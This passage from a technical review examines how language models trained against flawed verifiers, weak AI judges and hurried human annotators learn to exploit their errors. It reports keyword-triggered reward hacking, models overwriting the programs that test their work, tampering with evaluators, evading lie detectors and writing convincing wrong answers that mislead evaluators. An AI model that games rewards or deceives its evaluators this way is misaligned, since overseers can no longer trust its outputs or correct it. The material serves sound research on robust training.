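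The plateaus came from a loss of training signal. When the verifier approved near misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, which left GRPO almost nothing to learn from. The "Certainly" models similarly learned to open with that word and then do the sum, usually correctly, but the reward then did little to improve them further. Qwen could still solve 90.0% of the problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after clean training, but it had not learned to solve them consistently.

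With "python", the models inserted the word and also wrote Python-like code for the sum. They couldn't run the code, so they made up its output. One answer to the sum above was −33.054, when the correct value is 79.637. Training had rewarded a way of answering that was much worse for arithmetic.

### Predicting a plateau or a collapse

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

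C(t) = average of A*(y) over the answers y that contain the trigger t

Here A*(y) is the answer's advantage under a perfect verifier, which is its true reward minus the average true reward for answers to the same problem, divided by the spread of those rewards. C(t) is positive when answers containing the trigger are better than average and negative when they are worse.

They measured C(t) for short phrases in the untrained OLMo model's answers. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a verifier that approved any answer containing the phrase. Four examples show the pattern:

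| Phrase | Share of initial answers | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that tended to appear in good answers led to plateaus whether they were common or rare, because training made them more common along with correct work. A common phrase that tended to appear in bad answers led to collapse. With "reason step by", which came from the prompt, the model came to repeat its instructions instead of solving the problem. Rare phrases that tended to appear in bad answers usually did no harm, since they became rarer as the model learned to solve problems correctly.

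The initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much accuracy would suffer. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that approved near misses on both sides of the true value so that it approved them on only one side. The new verifier approved strictly fewer wrong answers, so its initial false positive rate was lower, but the trained models were also less accurate, especially OLMo. This is probably because one-sided errors train the model to answer consistently too high or too low, whereas two-sided errors leave the true value in the middle of the rewarded range.

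An extremely high error rate, by contrast, did little lasting harm when the errors were false negatives. One verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all correct answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that misled the language detector. Both models got better at arithmetic once they had found a way around the rule. They could not have improved on a type of problem if the verifier had rejected every answer to it, because no answer would have earned a reward.

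The outcome depends on the model as well as the verifier. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, never wrote "python", so the verifier error tied to that word did not affect its training. But it collapsed under most versions of the near-miss verifier, while the other two models only plateaued. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did not push it to improve.

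Errors that occur only part of the time are harder to exploit. When the verifier approved wrong answers containing "python" 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the error at all. A trick that fools annotators half the time may still be a problem when honest work earns little approval. In the arithmetic task, a model could eventually earn more than 80% approval by getting the sums right, but honest work in the two-style example earns only 48%, so a trick that works half the time can earn more.

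Some triggers were also hard to hit. When the verifier approved any answer within a narrow range of lengths, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. The main results held across other training algorithms, repeated runs and a 32-billion-parameter model. These results all come from one arithmetic task with errors that the researchers designed, whereas a real verifier may have several weaknesses that interact.

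### Alternating with a perfect checker

Egashira and colleagues tested whether using a perfect verifier at regular intervals could correct for a flawed one. For errors that had caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For the "python" error, one step in ten only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing it took using it on every second step.

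Even where accuracy recovered, the models usually kept the trigger. They learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which both verifiers accepted. Because the flawed verifier then approved every answer, it provided no learning signal, and nearly all further learning came from the steps that used the perfect verifier. In preference training, this would be like having experts label a small share of the answers. Accuracy might improve while the policy kept the habits that persuaded the other annotators. This would also require experts who could judge the answers correctly, and for some tasks there may be none.

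### Naturally leaky tests

The strongest evidence against expecting such damage comes from a preregistered experiment on naturally occurring errors in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version has about 105 tests per problem. Before training, 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones.

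Zhang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, with five runs using the original tests and five using the extended tests. The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward, but they scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 other problems graded with the extended tests. The upper confidence limit for that gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

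Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extended tests and found that about 48% were actually wrong. The rest had failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extended tests. Training also had opportunities to reinforce wrong programs. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, all the reward went to programs that failed the extended tests.

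The models did not learn to produce more wrong programs that earned reward. Programs that failed the extended tests made up about 15% of rewarded programs both early and late in training. On the problem that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, and Zhang found no signs of deliberate cheating. The models already made most of the same mistakes before training. Training seems to have rewarded existing errors without turning them into a strategy. Runs of 800 steps with two other model families also showed no increase in wrong programs, although a modest increase could have gone unnoticed in one family.

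The results probably differed from the arithmetic experiments because each gap in the tests was specific to one problem. A program that ignores negative numbers may pass if no test includes any, but the same shortcut will fail on the next problem. In the arithmetic experiments, the keyword "Certainly" worked on every sum. Annotators' shared habits seem more like the keyword, because a confident tone or tidy comments can accompany any wrong answer.

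The small gap on new problems is also weak evidence that bad rewards do little harm. Training with either set of tests improved the models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the unseen MBPP problems, so there was little improvement to lose. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the programs were short, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. Still, the result shows that a systematic error can inflate the reward substantially without doing measurable harm, and that a model does not always learn to exploit a persistent error.

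### When training finds an error

In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an error depends less on its rate than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. This explains both the arithmetic collapses and the harmless gaps in the MBPP tests. It also fits the gradual losses that Zhu and Kang found with wrong answer keys, since a policy can learn an individual wrong answer but cannot make an answer key wrong by changing its style.

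Training can reinforce a judge's mistake only if the policy produces an output that triggers it. Some AI judges approve answers that contain only a phrase such as "Thought Process:". When Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against one of these judges, 94.26% of its outputs became such a phrase. Li, Wu and Liu trained policies against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics, and five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The runs differed only in their random seed, so whether a policy learns to exploit a judge's error can depend on chance.

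A model's earlier training also affects whether it learns to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues let models overwrite the program that tested their work. Only two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. In a further experiment, six models first imitated worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two then began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while the other four did so little or not at all. A policy may therefore start reinforcement learning with an exploit it has already picked up from its training data.

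Policies exploit errors most readily when honest work earns little. In experiments by Wu and Tang, models tried to tamper with their evaluator, failed, went back to solving the problems and later succeeded in tampering. This happened most easily when legitimate reward was scarce. The two-style example shows why. If both styles are correct with the same probability c, the persuasive style's lead in approval is

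(0.7 − 0.2) × (1 − c) = 0.5 × (1 − c)

Persuasion adds 5 points of approval when the policy is right 90% of the time and 45 points when it is right 10% of the time. The incentive to persuade is therefore greatest on the problems where the policy is most often wrong, which may also be the ones annotators find hardest to judge.

A policy can take many training steps to find an error it can exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave AI judges eight artificial biases. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to find. A short training run could therefore end before a policy finds an error that a longer run would exploit. Gupta and Joshi note that nearly all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of answers, while the answers keep changing during training. They suspect that these rates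 understate how often policies produce exploitable errors, but nobody has measured this directly during training.

### What automatic checkers can stand in for

Most of these experiments used a verifier where preference training would use people and a reward model. This substitution is reasonable for studying what happens once some kind of wrong answer reliably earns approval. The training algorithm receives only a number, and it responds the same way whether that number comes from a keyword rule or from a reward model that learned to score confident answers highly. With a verifier, researchers can also compare the reward with the truth at every step, which is impossible on tasks where nobody knows the right answers.

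Tests with a verifier don't show which mistakes people make or how often a given trick works on them. People can also notice a trick and respond to it. The robot-hand researchers noticed the problem and changed the scene, whereas a keyword rule keeps approving "Certainly" even after a thousand uses. People may be less able to correct themselves when they have no better view to switch to. Experiments that put human evaluators in this position test this more directly.

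A keyword rule either applies to an answer or doesn't, whereas a reward model generalises from labelled answers to new ones. It may therefore reward a style that no annotator saw, or fail to learn a mistake that appears in only a few labels. The keyword experiments do not show which is more likely.

Questions about what people prefer may also have no correct answer for a verifier to check. Developers often use a rubric instead, a list of criteria that an AI judge applies to each output. The judge can misapply the rubric, and the rubric can leave out things that people care about. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi describe, observed both problems. With a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend, but judges comparing the answers without the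 rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge had applied the rubric more accurately, but the rubric was a poor guide to overall quality.

A stronger AI judge may also be an unreliable measure of the truth. In *Examining reasoning LLMs-as-judges in non-verifiable LLM post-training* (2026), policies trained with judges that reasoned before deciding learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used as their standard. One policy reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark. The researchers would have noticed wrong answers to sums at once, but to evaluate stories they needed separate evidence of what readers liked, which a high score from the judge could not provide.

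Gupta and Joshi mostly leave out reward models trained on human preferences, but they cite a study of preference-based reinforcement learning by Li, Kethireddy and Das, who made label errors depend on features of the behaviour being compared. In some settings, these errors significantly degraded a leading method designed to resist noisy labels, and a method with no explicit protection against noise often did better.

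## Preference training tested with supervisors who cannot judge reliably

A keyword rule makes only the mistakes its designer chose. To study the mistakes that weak models and hurried people make, researchers need supervisors who are actually unreliable and an answer key the supervisors never see. Two experiments come closest. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested whether larger models improved when small models and hurried people supervised them. Wen and colleagues measured whether people could still judge a model's answers after the model's training.

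### Small models supervising larger ones

Ye and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; BIRD, the database queries that Zhu and Kang later checked; and SaferPaca, which mixes ordinary instructions with harmful requests the model should refuse. They used Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B as supervisors and trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B (the number before each B is the model's parameter count in billions).

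Each supervisor learned from correct answers to half of the problems. It learned to write answers and to choose the better of two, with poor answers from half-trained copies of itself as the wrong choices. It then wrote a demonstration for each of the remaining problems, for which it had no answers to learn from, and the larger model learned to imitate these demonstrations. The larger model outperformed its supervisor in all four pairings, an example of weak-to-strong generalisation, but it did much worse than when it trained on correct demonstrations.

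Preference training did little to close that gap. In each round, the larger model wrote six answers per problem, the supervisor compared them in three pairs, and DPO trained on the 15% of comparisons about which the supervisor was most confident. When Gemma 2B supervised Mistral 7B on GSM8K, this selection raised accuracy after one round to 36%, from 32% when DPO used every comparison. But more rounds made the model worse, and DPO also added little or nothing in the other pairings.

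When Ye and colleagues took the GSM8K comparisons from the answer key, DPO improved the larger model even though the model had first been trained on flawed demonstrations, so the algorithm itself was not at fault. The BIRD results are harder to interpret because Zhu and Kang found errors in its training examples, so some of the "correct" answers were probably wrong.

### A penalty that is too weak or too strong

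The best strength for the KL penalty depended on the quality of the comparisons. With perfect comparisons on GSM8K, weaker penalties gave better results. With the supervisor's own comparisons, weak penalties led to overoptimisation and lowered accuracy, and only a narrow range of strong penalties gave any improvement. But a strong penalty also kept the model close to its starting point, and the starting model had already learned the supervisor's mistakes from the demonstrations.

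This is hard to avoid, because the best penalised policy multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. Suppose the model starts out giving a wrong answer nine times as often as the right one. Good labels can make the right answer more common only if exp(gap/β) is above 9, so β must be below gap/2.2. But with a penalty that weak, bad labels that cause an equally large error in the reward can make a wrong answer the more common one on a problem the model used to get right nine times out of ten.

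Loss functions designed for noisy labels did not solve the problem. The corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, which had worked well when labels were flipped at random, did slightly worse than ordinary DPO here. Ye and colleagues think this is because their supervisors' errors were systematic, though the flawed demonstrations may also have contributed.

### Correcting the demonstrations instead

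As an alternative, Ye and colleagues proposed iterative label refinement, which uses the supervisor's comparisons to improve the demonstrations. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train one copy of the larger model on each.
2. Have each copy answer the problems from the half it did not train on, since it may have memorised the mistakes in its own half.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration, skipping pairs that are too similar, such as two solutions with the same final number.
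4. Replace a demonstration when the supervisor prefers the new answer. Replace at most 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the most confident choices.
5. Train a fresh copy of the original pretrained model on the revised dataset.

When Gemma 2B supervised Mistral 7B, accuracy on GSM8K changed as follows:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
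| DPO corrected for random flips | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Refinement beat DPO in all four pairings. The difference is only about 4 points here, but the two methods used the same supervisor and their scores moved in opposite directions. Each round of refinement starts from the pretrained model, so the new model can move far from the previous one without inheriting its mistakes. It also learns by imitating answers the supervisor accepted, which probably puts less pressure on it to find answers that fool the supervisor.

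The supervisor's choices still mattered. When Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without asking the supervisor, performance fell on every task. They say that refinement improves the data as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time, but the exact threshold depends on the new answers. Suppose the new answers would correct n₁ wrong demonstrations and spoil n₂ right ones, and that the supervisor chooses correctly with probability a in both cases. Ignoring the 15% limit, the number of correct demonstrations rises if

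a × n₁ > (1 − a) × n₂

If the new answers would correct 150 demonstrations and spoil 100, refinement raises average accuracy as long as the supervisor is right more than 40% of the time. If they would correct 100 and spoil 150, the supervisor has to be right more than 60% of the time. This condition applies to the whole dataset, so it is weaker than the majority condition, which applies to each comparison. Refinement can therefore raise average accuracy while adding wrong answers of a kind the supervisor consistently prefers.

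### People with a minute per comparison

Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with online workers and Llama 3 70B. The workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison, and could not look anything up. One worker who was asked about random forests, a machine-learning method, described an unmapped woodland. In the comparison stage, a worker replaced that answer with the model's correct explanation.

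Refinement again improved the model more than DPO did, as judged by GPT-4o. DPO improved the model quickly and then levelled off when the penalty was weak, and improved it slowly when the penalty was strong. These results most resembled the simulations with unreliable demonstrations and *reliable* comparisons. Someone who cannot explain a random forest in two minutes may still recognise the better of two explanations. The human part of the study therefore provides little evidence about annotators who cannot judge the answers. The main evidence about unreliable comparisons comes from small models, whose mistakes may differ from people's.

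### Higher approval without better answers

Wen and colleagues used people as judges throughout. Besides the programming task, they used a reading task based on QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Llama-2-7B chose one of two possible answers and generated an argument for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. They earned twice as much for a correct decision as for a wrong one.

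The researchers trained the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For the reading task they tried two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programs they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded passing the two simplest tests. The evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training:

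| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases. Before training, evaluators judged the reading answers better than chance. After training with the task-specific reward, they were wrong on 58.5% of those answers, which is worse than chance. The task had not changed, but training had led the model to give answers that the evaluators could no longer judge reliably.

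Lack of effort does not explain this, since evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The wrong answers had become more convincing. The untrained model sometimes argued for one option and then for the other, while the trained model argued consistently and made up more plausible evidence. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one case, a program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

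Training did not use the evaluators' tests, so the model must have learned something more general than how to pass two particular tests. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports a similar distinction for AI judges. Their errors spread to new problems when the errors are tied to a form of answer, but not when they are tied to one particular answer.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct answers or the full test suite. Correctness rose and the false positive rate increased much less, so reinforcement learning alone did not make the models so misleading.

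### Agreement with each other and with the truth

Wen and colleagues checked that the two-test reward resembled human judgement by comparing it with the evaluators' verdicts on programs, and found a correlation of 0.59. The evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the full test suite.

If evaluators made independent mistakes, they would agree only because each of them had some knowledge of the truth. The correlation between two evaluators would then be the product of their correlations with the truth:

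0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24

The observed 0.63 is far higher, so the evaluators must have shared something besides the truth. The standard formula for a partial correlation, which removes the part due to the truth, gives

(0.63 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.51

If errors correlate at 0.51, a panel of any size is worth no more than about two independent evaluators under the earlier formula for effective votes.

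Evaluators' reliance on simple tests could explain much of this, because two simple tests predicted their verdicts better than the full suite did. But the correlations do not prove that everyone used the same shortcut, since evaluators may also have struggled with the same difficult programs. A program also counted as wrong if it failed even one of about 34 tests, so evaluators who correctly saw that a program was nearly right would have been counted as making the same error.

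### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the study and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward models never received the passage, so they could not check whether an argument was true. The policy received only the beginning, which was not enough to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. In those cases, the policy could earn more reward only by guessing and arguing persuasively.

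They first reproduced the original pattern for the general reward model, in which reward rose while correctness fell slightly. Then they gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to Llama-3.1-8B, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as reward rose.

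Chandna and colleagues conclude that the reported effects are probably much too large, although they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They did not repeat the human evaluations, the task-specific reading experiment or the programming experiment. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because people evaluating long texts cannot check everything either.

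That defence is reasonable for the reward model, because a judge who has not read the story is a fair stand-in for an annotator who cannot check an answer. It is weaker for the policy, because a model more capable than its annotators would normally have knowledge they lack. The most informative experiment would give the whole story to the policy but not to the reward model. Neither team ran it. Both models lacked the full passage in the original version and had it in the repaired one.

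The programming results are less affected. About 35% of the problem descriptions were cut short, but the policy received the others in full, and its reward came from running real tests. A limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code, which could explain part of the loss in readability.

### Comparing the two experiments

In both experiments, a run with accurate feedback improved correctness, so the unreliable feedback was probably responsible for most of the failure. Ye and colleagues' larger model stopped improving or got worse, but nobody tested whether its mistakes had become harder for people to notice. Wen and colleagues' models did become more convincing, but they had less opportunity to become more accurate, at least on the reading task.

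Preference training worked better when supervisors had what they needed to judge. DPO helped when the supervisors were hurried workers who could recognise a better explanation, and PPO helped in the repaired reading experiment, where the reward model was given the passage. So these experiments do not show that preference training fails whenever supervisors are weaker than the model or short of time.

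Time pressure is also an imperfect substitute for incompetence. Evaluators who lack the knowledge to recognize a bug would miss it however long they had. Their mistakes may therefore be more regular, and easier to exploit, than those of hurried evaluators who would find the bug if given an hour. The programming reward also differs from ordinary preference training because it applied one fixed rule to every program. A reward model trained on students' verdicts would have learned a noisier mixture of habits and real knowledge.

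Both studies used old and mostly small models. Wen and colleagues' policies had 7 billion parameters, and the largest model was Llama 3 70B. Today's models can solve far more problems honestly, which weakens the incentive to mislead, but they can probably also write more convincing wrong answers.

### Pretraining and the KL penalty as a defence

One can reasonably argue that a policy will not exploit its annotators even when they make systematic errors. Pretraining gives it a good idea of what correct answers look like, and the KL penalty keeps it close to a starting model that rarely tries to mislead. An exploit that is rare at first would need a much higher reward than other behavior to become common.

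*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested a case in which this defence can work. When a lie detector did not flag a lie, the simulated annotators preferred it to the truth 73% of the time. In some settings, models trained with GRPO gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time, but they learned to be honest when the KL penalty was strong enough or the detector was accurate enough.

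In their set-up, an undetected lie earned one point more than the truth. In theory, training therefore multiplies the odds of such a lie by exp(1/β). If 1% of answers are undetected lies at the start, the share rises to 7% at β = 0.5 and to 60% at β = 0.2. The penalty can keep lying rare only if lying is rare at the start. Cundy and Gleave used models that had already learned to be honest, so staying close to the starting model preserved their honesty. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the starting model had learned its supervisor's mistakes, and a strong penalty preserved those mistakes.

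The penalty can also fail when a few answers are extremely overrated. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger, a policy can get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. Suppose one answer in a million gets 1,000 undeserved points. Raising its frequency to 1% adds about 10 points to the average reward but increases the KL divergence by only about 0.08. They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can make the policy arbitrarily useful. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, though future ones may not.

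Annotator errors can lower accuracy even when the tails are light. In the earlier example with a plain and a persuasive style, accuracy fell even though the reward was an approval rate between 0 and 1, which made enormous errors impossible.

The strength of the pretraining defence depends on how common misleading answers are at the start. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses the relation

share of correct answers = p × (1 − q)

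where p is the share of answers the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are exploits. If p rises from 40% to 60% while q rises from 30% to 60%, correctness falls from 28% to 24%. In simulations that began with q = 10%, acceptance and correctness rose together for as long as the researchers tracked them. With q = 30%, correctness eventually fell, and with q = 50% it fell from the beginning.

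Wen and colleagues' models seem to have started in the dangerous part of this range. Chandna and colleagues put the models' initial accuracy at about 52% on the reading task and 35% on programs. Together with the evaluators' error rates, these figures imply that about 40% of the reading answers and 45% of the programs that evaluators approved before training were wrong. Most of these errors were probably not attempts to mislead, but training rewards any error that evaluators approve.

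Better pretraining may explain why Llama 3.1's correctness did not fall even with shortened passages, though the changed prompts could also be responsible. Rahman and colleagues found that tolerance of wrong labels depended on earlier training in the same subject. So the defence should be strongest on familiar tasks where the model usually gives honest and correct answers, and weaker on unfamiliar, difficult tasks, which annotators are also least able to judge.

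### Later experiments with weak judges

More recent experiments mostly replace people with AI judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), as in Wen and colleagues' study, judges came to pass more of the policies' answers, but the answers did not become more accurate. Within one model family, policies tended to exploit weaker judges sooner. The paper also describes an experiment by Zhou in which answers that fooled one judge also fooled judges from other model families, so switching judges might not reveal the problem.

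Training can also help at first and do damage later. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model without an answer key, rewarding it based on an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. The model's accuracy improved strongly and then collapsed while the reward continued to rise, so stopping early would have shown only the improvement. Including correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

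Preference training has also succeeded with weak supervisors. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained models with as few as 125 million parameters on part of a human preference dataset and had them label the rest. Larger models then trained on these labels, each weighted by

2 × (σ(score difference) − ½)

This weight is close to 0 when the small model is unsure and close to 1 when it is certain. With 20% of the human labels, this method did better than ordinary DPO did with all of them. Even without weights, the small models' labels mostly worked better than the human ones, as Tao and Li had found in 2025.

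These results seem to contradict those of Ye and colleagues, who also favoured confident comparisons, but the two studies used different tasks and measures. Afzali and colleagues used dialogues and summaries, which people can usually judge, and measured success with another reward model. A small annotator that learns what people generally prefer may remove some of their random errors, which would explain how it can outperform the original labels. If people share a bias, however, the small annotator will probably learn it, and the reward model that scores the results may have it too. Ye and colleagues checked answers to mathematics problems against a key, which would have exposed such an error.

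Training with a weak judge can also produce large improvements on checkable tasks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge could solve only about 66% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and quickly surpassed it. A judge can thus help train a model to solve problems better than the judge can, provided the judge can still recognise enough of the good answers.

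In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, policies trained with judges that did not reason before deciding showed severe reward hacking. Policies trained with reasoning judges got steadily better scores from a stronger judge, but they had partly learned to fool that judge too.

In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These figures are only a rough guide because the kind of error also matters. A more accurate judge can also keep rewarding some bad work. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a strong verifier agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time before training. During training, the panel rejected 15–21% of the criteria that the verifier newly credited in medical answers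 and 19–28% of those in science.

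## What can restore tolerance to bad labels

If 70% of the labels on a comparison favour program B, the labels alone cannot show whether 30% or 70% of them are wrong. A training method that uses only the labels must give the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

To correct a wrong majority, a developer therefore needs information from outside the labels. Remedies differ in what information they need and in which of the four conditions they can repair:

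| Remedy | Outside information | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the loss for one flip rate | The flip rate, which must be below 50% | None of the conditions, but it restores preferences that random flips have weakened |
| Treat errors as outliers or as flips within a budget | A low limit on the number of wrong labels | Independence, since a few errors may follow a pattern |
| Correct each pair separately | Which kinds of pair annotators get wrong | The majority condition and the learning of error patterns |
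| Help annotators judge | A helper whose claims annotators can check | The majority condition |
| Train only on easy comparisons | Which comparisons annotators judge well | The majority condition and the learning of error patterns, within the training data |
| Check a sample with trusted labels | Someone who is usually right where annotators are wrong | Nothing directly, but it shows which conditions fail |

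None of these remedies guarantees the fourth condition, that optimisation cannot exploit the remaining errors. Iterative label refinement probably weakens the pressure to exploit them, but it still depends on the supervisor's choices.

### Subtracting the expected effect of flips

The corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, which worked well on film reviews with randomly flipped labels, needs only the flip rate e. Let L be the ordinary DPO loss for a label as the annotator gave it, and L′ the loss for the same pair with winner and loser swapped. Then

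corrected loss = [(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e)

At a 30% flip rate, this is 1.75L − 0.75L′. For any one pair, write a for the loss on the correct label and b for the loss on the reversed label. The correct label turns up 70% of the time and contributes 1.75a − 0.75b. The reversed label turns up 30% of the time and contributes 1.75b − 0.75a. The average is

0.7(1.75a − 0.75b) + 0.3(1.75b − 0.75a) = a

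The terms in b cancel, so on average the policy trains as if no label had flipped, even though nobody knows which ones did. The correction also increases chance variation. At a 45% flip rate the formula becomes 5.5L − 4.5L′, which is often a small difference between two large numbers, and at 50% it divides by zero. A simpler method, conservative DPO, uses (1 − e)L + eL′. It makes the policy less confident in every label, but its average is not a, so some of the bias remains.

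The correction can make errors worse if the flip rate varies between pairs. In the earlier dataset, the flip rate is 20% on nine-tenths of the pairs and 70% on the remaining, hard pairs, for an average of 25%. A developer who sets e to 25% trains on 1.5L − 0.5L′. On the hard pairs, this loss averages 0.1a + 0.9b, whereas the ordinary loss averages 0.3a + 0.7b, so the correction makes training favour the worse output more strongly. Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels using a different loss designed for noisy labels, and found no improvement over the standard loss.

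### Other assumptions about the errors

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong labels as rare outliers. They give each label its own correction δ:

P(label) = σ(r(winner) − r(loser) + δ)

Training adds a penalty of λ|δ|, so a correction δ is used only when it improves the fit to the label by more than the penalty. At λ = 0.5, δ is zero when the reward model agrees with the label, and otherwise it exactly offsets the disagreement. A label that strongly conflicts with the reward model therefore has no more influence on training than a label on a pair that the reward model scores equally.

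The outliers may follow any pattern. In tests with simulated robots, some of the simulated annotators were short-sighted and gave too much weight to the end of each clip, and the method still beat standard training. But the guarantee requires errors to be rare. The bound on the squared error in the rewards is of the order of

(s + d)/n

where s is the number of wrong labels, n the number of labels and d the number of possible combinations of prompt and output. If a quarter of all labels are wrong, s/n stays at a quarter however many labels the developer collects.

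*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) assumes an attacker who can reverse any K of the N labels. In the log-linear policies it analyses, reversing a label changes that pair's contribution to each training update by a fixed amount, β times the difference between the two outputs' features. A developer can therefore calculate the size of the change before training, without knowing which labels are false. The method drops the K pairs whose label reversal would have the largest effect, or gives them less weight.

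If K of N labels are false, the false labels left after trimming can shift the average update by at most K/(N − K) times the largest change among the remaining pairs. That factor is about 0.01 if 1% of labels are false and a third if 25% are. Trimming also removes good labels, which biases training even when nobody has attacked the data. The guarantee covers mistakes by annotators who share a shortcut as well as deliberate attacks, as long as there are few mistakes.

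In the 70% example, these methods all in effect assume that B is better. A flip rate below one half implies that B is better. A low limit on the number of wrong labels implies the same, unless comparisons like this one are rare enough that all their errors fit within the limit.

The pair-by-pair correction of Xu and colleagues can do better because it looks for features that predict errors. They tested it by reversing the label on every pair that a formula selected, using features such as the outputs' lengths. They gave the method only the lengths. With 40% of labels reversed in a dataset where good and bad answers are easy to tell apart, a small model trained with the method picked the better answer 98.8% of the time, compared with 58.6% for ordinary DPO and 56.8% for the correction that assumes a single flip rate.

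This experiment, in which 60% of the labels were still right, shows that a method can recover the truth on pairs whose labels are all wrong if it can learn what a good answer looks like from other pairs and the errors depend on information the method is given. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimated flip rates converge quickly to the best values, assuming that the reward model or policy already predicts the true preferences. Real annotators' errors may depend on a hidden bug, which a method cannot detect from the lengths of two programs.

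### Helping annotators judge

According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), when human approval does not indicate correctness, developers can improve the reward signal on the hard task or train on easier tasks and rely on generalisation to the hard one. Improving the signal usually means helping annotators choose correctly more often than chance on comparisons they would otherwise get wrong.

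A critique points to a specific flaw. If a critic supplies an input that crashes a program, an annotator who could never have found the bug can run the program and see the crash. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. This assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

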